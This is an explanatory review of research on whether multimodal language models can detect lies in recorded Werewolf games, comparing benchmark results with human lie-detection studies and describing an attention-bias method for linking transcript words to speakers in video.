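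A simpler explanation is that NEUTRAL is usually the right answer. It is correct for 84.5% of the novice statements and about 73% of the YouTube ones, so it is a good guess when a statement is hard to classify. The models weren't given these proportions, but the conversation in their input was mostly questions and chatter.

This can't be the full explanation, however, because the models also favour NEUTRAL where it is almost never right. Only 2 of the 53 role declarations by novices were NEUTRAL. Labelling all of them TRUE would have been 77.4% accurate, while the models averaged 15.7%. GPT-4o-mini reached 28.3%, or 15 of the 53, even though it was good at recognising that a player was declaring a role.

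The wording of the labels probably contributes to the problem. The prompt defines TRUE and FALSE by what the speaker "knows with certainty". NEUTRAL is for statements whose truth "cannot be determined based on the speaker's known information". Carla knows whether she was the Robber, so her claim to have been the Robber is never NEUTRAL under this definition. But the model doesn't have Carla's information. Its input states that players' information is private and that anyone may lie, and there is no label for "I can't tell". A model that correctly concludes it can't tell has to guess or choose NEUTRAL, and the benchmark counts NEUTRAL as a failure to recognise a factual claim.

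This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini, a newer model built to reason at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o-mini. More careful reasoning about what a listener can know would lead to more NEUTRAL answers. Twelve models that differ in maker and training are too few to establish this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before answering, used the other labels more successfully.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a "can't tell" label, or by first asking whether the statement is a factual claim and then how likely it is to be a lie. If a model gave Ben's lie a 60% chance of being a lie and Carla's honest claim a 20% chance, those estimates would be useful even if it answered NEUTRAL for both. The current scoring would count both answers as wrong. Until someone runs such a test, the proportions and wording of the labels explain the frequent NEUTRAL answers better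 than a missing theory of mind does.

### How well would people do?

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models are "not yet competent social agents". That implies a comparison with people, but this test seems to have no human score. The people who checked the labels for MIDA and InfoCon had evidence that the models weren't given, and Bian and colleagues say that their checkers' agreement doesn't measure how well people do from the clips alone. A fair comparison would require people to read the same transcripts up to the same point and choose among the same three labels, without seeing the cards.

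Models might not judge statements in recorded Werewolf games very well. The closest results from games played by people come from Mafia, the game on which Werewolf is based, and concern players' roles rather than single statements. In *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia*, people played by text, and a classifier then separated the mafia from the bystanders with 70.3% accuracy, better than the human players did. The classifier could use simple differences in behaviour, such as the mafia's tendency to talk more. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) describes work by Yoo and Kim in which language models read transcripts of human Mafia games and identified the mafia significantly more often than chance.

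Identifying a role is easier in one respect, because the model can combine clues from a whole game and doesn't have to decide which sentence was a lie. But these results show that transcripts of such games contain usable evidence about who is hiding something, and that human players miss some of it. MIDA's recordings also include the players' votes, so researchers could at least compare how often the models and the players identified a Werewolf.

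### Newer models

Kang and colleagues ran the commercial models between August 2025 and January 2026, and several were already old. They used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two GPT-5 models were the small versions, and the open models have only seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. By the end of 2026, the leading models were several generations newer. None seems to have a published MIDA score, so the benchmark can't show how well current models do. They reason much better than the tested models, which should help when a claim contradicts the rules or an earlier statement, but won't help when the conversation doesn't show whether a claim is true.

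Results from other collections are a partial substitute. *MISID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 and early 2026 on videos of other strategy games in which players deceive and vote each other out. The collection has 3,962 segments of speech from 15 people, 2,191 truthful and 1,771 containing lies. It has no NEUTRAL label, so random guessing would score 50%, and always answering "truth" would score 55% on the whole collection.

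Given only text, Grok-4-Fast detected lies with 61.5% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 57.7% and GPT-5.1 with 53.9%. Gemini 3 Flash, which received video, also scored 53.9%. The older GPT-4o scored 49.8% from text. The ten text-only results averaged 44.3%, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Many of these scores are exact multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the models were tested on only about 26 items. Grok-4-Fast's 61.5% would be 16 correct out of 26, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 78%, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 would be one item. The study therefore can't show whether newer models are better at detecting lies, or whether the best of them do better than they would by always answering "truth".

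Bian and colleagues' InfoCon has a much larger test set, with 4,022 clips from films and Werewolf games. For one of its measures, models judge only whether the speaker's behaviour is consistent with truthful communication. Always answering "consistent" would be right for 56.1% of the test clips. Without training on the task, Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba that accepts both video and sound, reached 59.4%, and Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite, a 2026 model from the Chinese company ByteDance, reached 55.3%. Sampling error is small with this many clips, so both models were close to the 56.1% baseline. But each clip lasts at most twelve seconds and comes without the earlier conversation. A model that hears Ben claim to be the Troublemaker, but not what Ana and Carla said before, has little to judge by except his face and voice.

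## What faces, gestures and voices add to the transcript

Studies of how well people detect lies give some idea of how much a model could gain from seeing Ben's face or hearing his voice. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people, without training or special equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, each person judged 16 messages of just under a minute, half of which were lies. On average, people were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. These figures aren't comparable with MIDA's binary accuracy, because the judges had only two labels to choose from.

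People did better on truths because they called most messages true. Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. Levine's colleague David Markowitz says in MSUToday (2025) that doubting everyone would take a lot of effort and strain relationships. Because people tend to believe messages, their accuracy depends on the mix of truths and lies. The same judges, with no change in their ability to tell the two apart, would be right about 60% of the time if nine in ten messages were true and about 48% if nine in ten were lies. Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, so *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

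### Words, voices and faces

People in these experiments were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, which is almost exactly chance, 53.0% with sound alone, and 54.0% with both. These averages come from different experiments, but the pattern was similar when researchers compared several forms of presentation within one experiment. In those comparisons, people did worse with silent video than with a transcript, and their results from transcripts, sound, and video with sound did not differ significantly.

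A model tested on MIDA already has the transcript, so pictures and sound help only to the extent that they add to the words. People seem to gain too little from them for studies to detect the benefit reliably.

This is probably because liars don't behave very differently from honest speakers. *Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Liars were less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. Many other behaviours had little or no connection with lying. Some of the useful cues are in the story itself, so a transcript preserves them. Even the published effects may be too large. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Timothy Luke used simulations to show that small studies, few estimates per cue and a preference for publishing positive results could greatly inflate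 them.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond concluded that people fail to detect lies mainly because the cues are weak, rather than because they hold mistaken beliefs about how liars behave. One such belief, found all over the world, is that liars avoid eye contact (Levine, 2018). Hartwig and Bond compared the behaviour that makes people seem dishonest with the behaviour that actually accompanies lying, and found that the two overlapped considerably.

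DePaulo and colleagues found stronger cues to deception when speakers were motivated to succeed, particularly if their identity rather than money was at stake, and when the lie concealed a transgression. Cues may therefore be especially weak in a party game. But motivation can affect honest speakers too. In Bond and DePaulo's silent-video studies, people judged 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful, compared with 47% of motivated ones. An honest Villager who badly wants to be believed may look as guilty as Ben.

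Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested how altering a speaker's video affects viewers' trust and their ability to detect lies. In two experiments with 2,000 participants in total, people watched six short videos of speakers telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Participants saw the original videos, retouched versions with a virtual background, or versions with an animated avatar in place of the speaker. In the second experiment, each participant saw a mixture. Viewers trusted speakers in the altered videos less and felt less confident in their judgments, but they were just as accurate.

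This result fits truth-default theory better than the idea that facial expressions reveal lies. It doesn't prove that faces contain no clues, because people who pick up few clues from a face would judge about as well without seeing it.

### Do groups of people do better?

Werewolf players can discuss who is lying, and there is some evidence that this helps. Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley asked people to judge videotaped statements either individually or in groups of three. According to Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015), the groups were right 61.7% of the time in one experiment and 60.3% in a larger one, while individuals were right about 53.6% of the time in both. With high-stakes lies, groups were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%, so both were close to chance. Klein and Epley attributed the groups' advantage to discussion rather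 than to averaging people's separate opinions.

*Individual and small group accuracy* (Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues, 2004) used videos of ten students giving their opinions on the death penalty or smoking in public. Groups of six judged lies more accurately than individuals did, but were no better at judging truths.

*Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, mentions two studies that found no advantage for groups, one with pairs and one with groups of three to six, though the second used only two speakers. In their own experiment, 250 people judged written stories about holidays, and most of them then read other people's verdicts and reasons before answering again. Across all conditions, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%. These figures are higher than usual because the researchers had chosen stories that people judged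 correctly about 60% of the time. Reading thirteen other opinions rather than one made no significant difference. People in a control condition read only a summary of the story before answering again. The difference between their improvement and that of people who read one opinion narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051), so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

If discussion does help, a model that reads only the transcript can already get part of the benefit. For example, when Carla says she noticed Ben glancing at Ana, her remark appears in the transcript. The model would still miss glances that nobody mentions.

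### Adding frames from the video

Kang and colleagues tested how adding video frames affected GPT-4o-mini's judgments of the novice recordings. From the transcript alone, the model judged 50 of the 127 factual claims correctly (39.4%). It judged 49 correctly (38.6%) with one frame added and 45 (35.4%) with three. Its macro-F1, however, rose from 44.5 to 47.0 with one frame and to 46.6 with three.

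Macro-F1 can rise in this way because it also includes the NEUTRAL statements. If the accuracy figures are right, GPT-4o-mini gave 25 more correct answers overall with one frame than without it, but one fewer on factual claims, so it must have got 26 more NEUTRAL statements right. Each joke that the model stops calling a lie improves its precision for FALSE, even if it catches no more lies. A frame that shows everyone laughing might well help it recognise a joke. Kang and colleagues don't give separate F1 scores for TRUE and FALSE in this test, so their results don't show whether the frame helped the model detect lies.

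The same frame made the model worse at recognising players' persuasion strategies. Its average F1 fell from 53.9 to 51.1, and its score for questions fell from 72.0 to 63.2. The words of each question were still in the prompt, so the model seems to have become worse at using them.

The earlier conversation mattered much more than a picture. Without the conversation, GPT-4o-mini judged only 17 of the 127 claims correctly, 33 fewer than with it, while adding a picture changed the number by one. Some of the drop may reflect greater caution, since the model also judged many more NEUTRAL statements correctly, raising its overall accuracy from 66.3% to 72.2%.

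### Social Chain-of-Thought

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Kang and colleagues designed a version called Social Chain-of-Thought (SoCoT), which makes the model describe the speaker's behaviour before judging the statement. It has three steps:

1. **Describe the cues.** For a face, the model scores nine categories, such as fear, contempt and contemplation, from 0 to 1 and describes the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. For a body, it describes posture, gestures and gaze. For a voice, it turns the loudness, average pitch and jitter into labels such as "Elevated" or "Shaky / Tense".
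2. **Infer the speaker's state of mind.** The model combines the description with the conversation to suggest what the speaker knows, what they may want and whom they are trying to influence.
3. **Decide.** The model labels the statement and explains its choice. In the experiments, the researchers combined this step with the second.

The table gives the results on the novice recordings. Kang and colleagues tested the frames and the combinations only on GPT-4o-mini.

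| Input | GPT-4o-mini: claims right, out of 127 | GPT-4o-mini: macro-F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: claims right, out of 127 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 50 | 44.5 | 43 | 48.8 |
| One frame | 49 | 47.0 | – | – |
| Three frames | 45 | 46.6 | – | – |
| SoCoT, face | 41 | 47.1 | 35 | 45.8 |
| SoCoT, body | 48 | 47.2 | 37 | 46.1 |
| SoCoT, voice | 46 | 46.4 | 39 | 46.5 |
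| Face and body | 33 | 35.7 | – | – |
| Face and voice | 35 | 38.3 | – | – |
| Body and voice | 43 | 35.7 | – | – |
| Face, body and voice | 19 | 31.4 | – | – |
| Random guessing | 42 | 23.7 | 42 | 23.7 |

All three versions of SoCoT made each model judge fewer claims correctly. They raised GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 by about two to three points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by a similar amount. Kang and colleagues suggest the results differ because GPT-4o-mini is better at connecting pictures with words. A simpler explanation is that SoCoT made both models answer NEUTRAL more often. Without SoCoT, GPT-4o-mini got only about 71% of the NEUTRAL statements right, compared with about 84% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it had more to gain.

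Some of GPT-4o-mini's improvement may not come from faces or voices. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and no description of the cues, it reached a macro-F1 of 45.9 and judged 52 claims correctly. With SoCoT, it reached 46.9 and judged 45 claims correctly in that comparison, figures that match the average of the face, body and voice versions. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting therefore achieved more than half of the macro-F1 gain without any cues, and without the loss on factual claims.

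GPT-4o-mini did much worse when given face, body and voice cues together, judging 19 claims correctly (15.0%), 31 fewer than from the transcript alone. Its macro-F1 of 31.4 was barely above the 30.5 that always answering NEUTRAL would score. The model also got about 63 more NEUTRAL statements wrong, so it wasn't just becoming more cautious. Kang and colleagues give few details of how they combined the inputs. If some answers were unusable, perhaps because they were in the wrong format, that could account for part of the drop.

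Kang and colleagues interpret these tests in opposite ways. In the main text, they say the gain from one frame confirms that judging deception requires visual cues. In the appendix, they call their results "profoundly counter-intuitive" and conclude that extra inputs significantly harm performance. The appendix's conclusion better fits the evidence on factual claims, where no added picture or description of the speaker improved on the transcript. The gain from one frame shows at most that a picture can help a model separate claims from chatter.

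### Three explanations

The extra inputs may have failed to help because the cues carry little information, because the models interpret them badly, or because the researchers removed useful information when they prepared the recordings. More than one of these explanations could be true, and there is some evidence for each.

Research on people suggests that the cues are weak. That would explain why a model gained nothing from a picture, but not why its results got much worse when it received several descriptions at once, since a competent judge could ignore useless information and do as well as before. Human performance is also not an upper limit. Hamlin and colleagues point out that statistical models based on measured cues have predicted truthfulness better than people have.

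Training a model to use video hasn't produced large gains on these games either. When Lai and colleagues added video to the small language models they had trained to recognise persuasion strategies, average F1 improved by 0 to 1.2 points. Their best model scored 61.0 with or without video. However, recognising an accusation is a different task from detecting a lie, and the transcript may already contain most of the information needed to recognise one.

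More direct evidence shows that models read faces badly. *HumanSense* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave people and models the same sets of 30 questions about videos. People identified the emotion on a face in 28 of 30 questions, compared with 15 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts video and sound, and 7 for GPT-4o. When the question was whether a speaker was lying, people got 16 right and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got 17. Because people did poorly at detecting lies even though they read faces well, a model that matched them at recognising expressions might get very little better at detecting lies.

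On the full set of questions about lying, nine of the ten models scored between 50.0% and 56.5%, and GPT-4o scored 31.0%. If the set has 200 questions, which is consistent with the scores, the 95% confidence interval for the best model is about 50% to 63%. Models newer than these, which date from 2025 or earlier, may read faces better.

An older commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had similar trouble with recordings of people. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran twelve studies that varied the form of the recording, its length and the proportion of lies, among other things. The model's best accuracy was 57.7%, when speakers talked about their feelings towards friends. Tekip, in *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, reports accuracies of 85.8% for lies and 19.5% for truths. The model scored well on lies because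 it judged most speakers to be lying. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, close to the human average.

Preparing the recordings could also have removed most of the useful information. Suppose Ben hesitates before naming the Troublemaker, glances at Ana and then smiles. A single frame might show only the smile. Three numbers describing his voice leave out the pause, the speed of his speech and any change of tone mid-sentence. The prompt also compares each voice with general ranges, such as 85 to 180 hertz for men's average pitch, rather than with how that player usually sounds. A man with a naturally high or unsteady voice would get the same labels whether he was lying or not. In Bond and DePaulo's experimental comparisons, people were right 55.9% of the time if they had already been exposed to the speaker and 52.3% if they hadn't.

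### How to tell them apart

Researchers could separate the explanations by giving people and models the same statements in the same forms. One group of people would read the transcript up to the statement. A second would also get the still frames and written descriptions that the model receives, and a third would watch the full recording up to that point. Everyone would estimate how likely the statement was to be a lie, which would avoid the difficulties with the NEUTRAL label.

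| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People do no better with the full recording than with the transcript | The cues contain little that people can use |
| People do better with the full recording, but not with the stills and descriptions | The preparation removes useful cues |
| People do better with the stills and descriptions, but the model does not | The model reads the cues badly |

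Even if people gained nothing from the full recording, a program might detect patterns they miss, so researchers would still need to train a classifier on some players and test it on others. They should also test a model that accepts continuous video and sound on the full recordings. If it did better with the recordings than with the stills and descriptions, that would be further evidence that useful information was lost in preparing the stills and descriptions.

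Another useful test would be to give the model a picture of the same player from a different moment. If Ben's face from ten minutes earlier changed the scores as much as his face during the lie, the model would be responding to having a picture rather than to his expression. Kang and colleagues didn't include this comparison, so even the gain from one frame may not depend on what the frame shows.

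Researchers should check separately whether the model can perceive the cues. *What Does the Model See?* (2026) describes a useful method, removing the sound from a video while keeping the frames the same. On seven questions about what people said in news videos, removing the sound changed the scores of two of Google's Gemma models by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two other models lost 0.05 and 0.07. The Gemma models could transcribe English speech well, but when asked whether a clip contained music, they answered yes for at most 2% of the clips. A model might similarly transcribe every word Ben says but miss the tremor in his voice. Researchers could find such gaps by asking the model which of two recordings sounds shakier, or where Ben is looking, before asking it about lies.

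MIDA has about 536 factual claims, which is too few for this experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 55%, researchers would need roughly 1,500 claims in each condition if the conditions used different claims, or fewer if they all used the same ones.

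## How attention links words to the right speaker

A model can use a speaker's face to judge a statement only if it knows which face belongs to the speaker. With four people around a table, it has to match the speaker's name in the transcript to a face, then work out whom that person is looking at or pointing to. If a player named Ben says "he's the Werewolf now" and the model takes "he" to mean the wrong player, it will check the wrong claim, however well it reasons afterwards.

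### Who is "he"?

The MMSI tasks of Lee and colleagues test this step without asking whether anyone is lying.

| Task | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking target identification | Carla: "Did you look at my card?" | Whom is Carla talking to? |
| Pronoun coreference resolution | Ana: "I think he's lying." | Who is "he"? |
| Mentioned player prediction | Dev: "Let's vote for [name hidden]." | Whose name is missing? |

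The first task uses only sentences with "you" or "your", and the pronoun task only those with "he", "she", "him", "her" or "his". Three people chose the answers from the videos and transcripts. In trials on the same material, their agreement was between 0.85 and 0.96 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The missing names needed no human judgment, because the original transcripts contain them. The transcripts replace players' names with "Player1", "Player2" and so on, so a name gives no hint of what a player looks like.

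Lee and colleagues found visual features useful only after matching people to their words. Adding features that summarised the whole scene to BERT, an early language model from Google, changed its accuracy on the YouTube games by −2.1 to +1.1 percentage points. They then tracked each player's body, matched it to the player's number in the transcript, and gave the model the positions of the speaker's head and arms and of everyone else at the table. Accuracy rose by 6.9 points for identifying whom the speaker was addressing, 5.6 for working out whom a pronoun referred to, and 4.2 for filling in missing names. With RoBERTa, a stronger language model, the gains were 2.1, 4.0 and 2.6 points.

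The best evidence of whom someone is addressing often comes after they speak. If Ana answers "No, I looked at Dev's", Carla was probably talking to Ana. The BERT-based system identified 40.2% of speaking targets from the sentence alone, 59.1% when it also had the preceding lines, and 72.7% when it had the following lines as well. Adding the following lines helped much less with pronouns (63.4% to 65.9%), probably because "he" usually refers to someone the players have already mentioned.

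An assistant that has to respond immediately doesn't have those later lines, so the OnlineMMSI version of the tasks hides them. Li and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 66.7% for speaking targets and from 80.0% to 73.3% for the other two tasks. The scores would fit 30 questions per task, so each drop would be two questions. GPT-4o, without training on the tasks, scored between 35% and 39% in the online version, compared with 21% to 24% for guessing.

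Li and colleagues tried two ways to make up for the missing lines. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict the next four turns of the conversation as well as answer the question, and they drew coloured boxes and body outlines on the video frames to show which player was which. Prediction alone raised accuracy on speaking targets in the YouTube games from 60.8% to 64.0%, while the drawings alone raised it to 61.5%. For pronouns, combining the methods worked better than using either alone, raising accuracy from 62.9% to 68.8%.

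### When video doesn't help

Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction*, compared versions of the same model with and without video. On the YouTube games, Qwen2.5 identified 66.3% of speaking targets, resolved 77.0% of pronouns and filled in 61.7% of missing names from the transcript alone. With video added, it scored 63.3%, 77.2% and 58.3%. On OnlineMMSI, video raised the three scores by 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2 points.

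The test has 1,921 questions, or about 640 per task, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way. The two losses of about three points could be partly due to chance, but the results show no sign that video helped with the full conversation.

The same model can use video in other material. On TVQA+, a set of multiple-choice questions about scenes from television series, video raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 85.1%. Some of those questions are about what a character is doing, which a transcript may not mention. The scenes also have fewer speakers, 1.9 on average compared with 4.1 in the games.

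### How to measure attention

Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was failing to connect the players' labels with their places in the picture, so they measured its cross-modal attention. To calculate attention, the model multiplies each token's list of numbers, x, by two tables of numbers that it learned in training. One multiplication gives the token's "query" and the other gives its "key". The raw score between token i and token j is:

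s(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d

W_Q and W_K are the learned tables. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, so the score is high when the query and the key match well. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the lists, stops long lists from producing extreme scores. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

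Attn(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k))

For cross-modal attention, i is a word and j is one of the small squares of the picture. Ouyang and colleagues drew on boxes that mark each speaker's place in the picture, and calculated two alignment scores for each label:

- AttnMax is the largest weight that the label gives to any single square in that person's box.
- AttnMean is the average weight that it gives to all the squares in the box.

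If a box had four squares with weights of 0.04, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, AttnMax would be 0.04 and AttnMean 0.015.

They calculated these scores for Qwen2.5-VL on 1,921 images from the games, with labels such as "speaker 2". For comparison, they used 1,110 photographs from COCO, a large collection of pictures of everyday objects, with labels such as "cat".

| Pictures and input | AttnMax, in hundredths | AttnMean, in ten-thousandths |
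|---|---|---|
| COCO objects | 9.23 | 15.56 |
| Players, labels only | 4.54 | 3.26 |
| Players, with box coordinates in the text | 4.49 | 3.93 |
| Players, with coloured boxes drawn on the picture | 6.29 | 5.29 |
| Players, after fine-tuning with box coordinates | 6.82 | 6.32 |
| Players, with Ouyang and colleagues' method | 17.09 | 26.20 |

The average attention weight for players was about a fifth of that for objects. Coordinates made little difference. Drawn boxes helped more, but attention was concentrated along their edges rather than on the people inside. In one example, the label for speaker 3 also drew attention to speaker 2. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of a task) roughly doubled the average weight.

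### Is "speaker 2" a label like "cat"?

The model has learned to recognise cats from many pictures, but the label "speaker 2" doesn't describe what anyone looks like. If someone showed you a photograph of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev and asked you to point to speaker 2, you couldn't do it either. We should therefore expect a low score for labels alone, even from a model that works well.

Coordinates and drawn boxes make the test fairer because they identify each person in the input. The scores were still low, so the model probably has some difficulty using this information. But AttnMean also depends on the size of the box. A total weight of 0.1 averages 0.001 over 100 squares and only 0.00025 over 400. Ouyang and colleagues don't report adjusting for this, so differences in box size could explain part of the gap between objects and players. AttnMax should be less sensitive to size, and on that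 measure the players' score is about half the objects' score, compared with a fifth on AttnMean.

Neither measure compares the attention weight on the right player with the weight on the others. If "speaker 2" gave equal weight to all four faces and that weight then doubled, both scores would double, although the model would be no better at telling the players apart. Researchers could compare the weight on the right player's box with the weight on everyone else's. They could also use more similar labels, such as "the woman in the red jumper" for a player and "cat 2" for one of several cats.

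Higher alignment scores didn't clearly make the model more accurate. After fine-tuning with coordinates, Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.8% for speaking targets, 76.6% for pronouns and 62.4% for missing names, about the same as the version that had only the transcript.

### Adding a bias towards the speaker

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy changes the attention calculation directly. It has five steps:

1. Give each word in the transcript the label of the person who said it. A word that names a person, such as "speaker 2", gets that person's label instead.
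2. Use the boxes supplied with the dataset to find the squares that show each speaker in each frame.
3. Choose the attention heads to change. A head is one of the sets of attention weights that each layer calculates. For every head, add up the weight that each word gives to all the speakers' boxes, and take the average over the words. The head is "active" if this average exceeds a threshold, λ, which was 0.00005 in the main experiments.
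4. In each active head, find the largest raw score between a word and any square in any speaker's box. Multiply it by a strength setting, α, which was 1 in the main experiments. Add the result to the word's raw scores for the squares that show its own speaker at that moment.
5. Apply softmax as usual.

Suppose the model is processing a word that Ben said, and the only tokens available are one square showing Ben and one showing Dev. Both have a raw score of 2. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, each gets a weight of 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39), or 0.50. The bias equals the largest score, 2, and adding it to Ben's score raises that score to 4.

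| | Raw score | Weight before | Score with bias | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's square | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Dev's square | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.12 |

In a real conversation, most of the weight goes to other words and the rest of the picture. If Ben's and Dev's squares each started with 5% and everything else had 90%, the same bias would raise Ben's share to 28%.

Because the bias depends on the largest raw score, a word such as "yeah", which has little connection with anything visible, gets a smaller bias than a player's name. The bias can also correct a mistake. If Ben is the right speaker but his square has a score of 2 and Dev's has 3, the bias would be 3 and would raise Ben's score to 5. But raw scores can be negative. If all of a word's scores for the speakers were negative, the bias would be negative too, and the published formula would shift attention away from the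 right speaker.

When Ben says "he's the Werewolf now", the method directs attention from every word, including "he", to Ben. To link "he" to Dev, the model still has to detect that Ben is looking at him.

### Did accuracy improve?

Ouyang and colleagues trained three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, with and without the bias. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the YouTube games. In the comparison versions marked "video and boxes", the prompt lists the coordinates of each player's box.

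| | Target: MMSI | Target: OnlineMMSI | Pronoun: MMSI | Pronoun: OnlineMMSI | Name: MMSI | Name: OnlineMMSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21.0 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5, transcript only | 66.3 | 59.3 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 61.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, video | 63.3 | 59.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 | 58.3 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, video and boxes | 64.8 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 75.9 | 62.4 | 50.2 |
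| Qwen2.5-VL, with bias | 68.5 | 62.4 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 66.0 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and boxes | 66.1 | 60.6 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 62.4 | 51.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, with bias | 68.0 | 61.0 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 63.3 | 52.9 |
| InternVL3, video and boxes | 65.0 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 76.6 | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| InternVL3, with bias | 69.7 | 62.6 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | 55.2 |

The bias improved all 18 scores by 0.4 to 4.7 points compared with video and boxes. Many of these gains are within the margin of error, and the 18 comparisons use the same recordings, but such a consistent pattern would still be surprising if the bias did nothing. On TVQA+, the three models gained 1.2, 1.5 and 3.5 points.

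The transcript-only score is the more important comparison for deciding whether to use video. Qwen2.5-VL with the bias beat it by 2.2, 1.6 and 4.3 points on MMSI and by 3.1, 3.8 and 4.1 on OnlineMMSI, so video became useful, but only modestly. Ouyang and colleagues give no transcript-only scores for the other two models.

RoBERTa, a much older model, does better than InternVL3 at identifying speaking targets. It scored 72.4% from the transcript alone in Lee and colleagues' experiments, compared with 69.7% for InternVL3 with video and the bias. It scored lower on the other two tasks. The studies prepared their inputs differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the choice and training of the language model can matter as much as how the video is handled.

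#### Which settings worked

Ouyang and colleagues tested different settings on Qwen2.5-VL and got the best results on three of the four tasks by changing only the middle layers (10 to 19 of the 28). On the pronoun task, changing every layer gave 79.1%, compared with 78.6% for the middle layers alone.

Within the middle layers, changing some heads worked better than changing all of them. With a bias in every head, accuracy was 65.4% for speaking targets and 61.2% for missing names, both slightly below the transcript-only scores. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that some heads deal with word order or the text itself, so biasing them towards the picture disrupts them. Changing only 9% of the model's heads produced most of the gain.

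The results also depended on the strength of the bias. At half and double the standard strength, scores for speaking targets were 66.8% and 66.7%, barely above the 66.3% achieved with the transcript alone. A fixed bias of 100, which would direct nearly all of an active head's attention to the speaker, reduced accuracy on missing names to 53.8%.

Ouyang and colleagues made these comparisons on the test questions and mention no separate set for choosing the settings, so the best settings may partly reflect quirks of this test. Reassuringly, the same threshold also worked on InternVL3.

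#### What the model had to be told

The method requires knowing who said each line and where that person is in every frame. A supplement to the conference version of *Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction* (2026) tests using tracking software that is given each speaker's bounding box in the first frame and follows the speaker from there. Accuracy fell by less than one point on each MMSI task. This is encouraging for board games and video meetings, where people mostly stay in their seats, but someone still had to identify the players at the start.

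The supplement also reports results without training on the tasks. Qwen2.5-VL gained 4.9 points on speaking targets, 4.7 on pronouns and 2.3 on missing names. InternVL3 gained 2.0, 1.4 and 0.4. Neither model improved on TVQA+, and the bias made both take about 26% longer to answer its questions.

Another possible problem is that the method reveals the answer in the missing-name task. It gives a word that names a player that player's label, and the example prompt for this task shows a real name and asks which speaker it belongs to. If the software treated that name like any other, the bias would indicate the correct speaker. The description of the method makes no exception for it. The gains on MMSI were only 0.9 to 3.6 points, less than you would expect if the models could read off the answer, but researchers should rule this out before relying on the results.

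Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the method on lie detection, although some of them also created MIDA. The method might help detect lies when a claim depends on a pronoun or a gesture. Researchers could measure the potential gain by replacing every "he" and "you" in MIDA's transcripts with the right player's name. If a model judged the statements no better after that, linking words to faces more accurately probably wouldn't help much either, unless the model could also learn from the speaker's expression.

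### Does attention explain a model's answer?

In one of Ouyang and colleagues' examples from television, Qwen2.5-VL answered that a character called Penny was raising her hand, when it was actually another character, Beverley. A map of the model's attention showed that much of the weight from Penny's name fell on Beverley. With the bias, the weight moved to Penny and the model answered correctly. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention can explain a model's answers, so the map may not show why the model made its mistake.

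Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights in text models often didn't correlate with another measure of importance, an estimate of how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction. If a model would give the same answer while attending to other words, its original weights can't be the only possible explanation for that answer.

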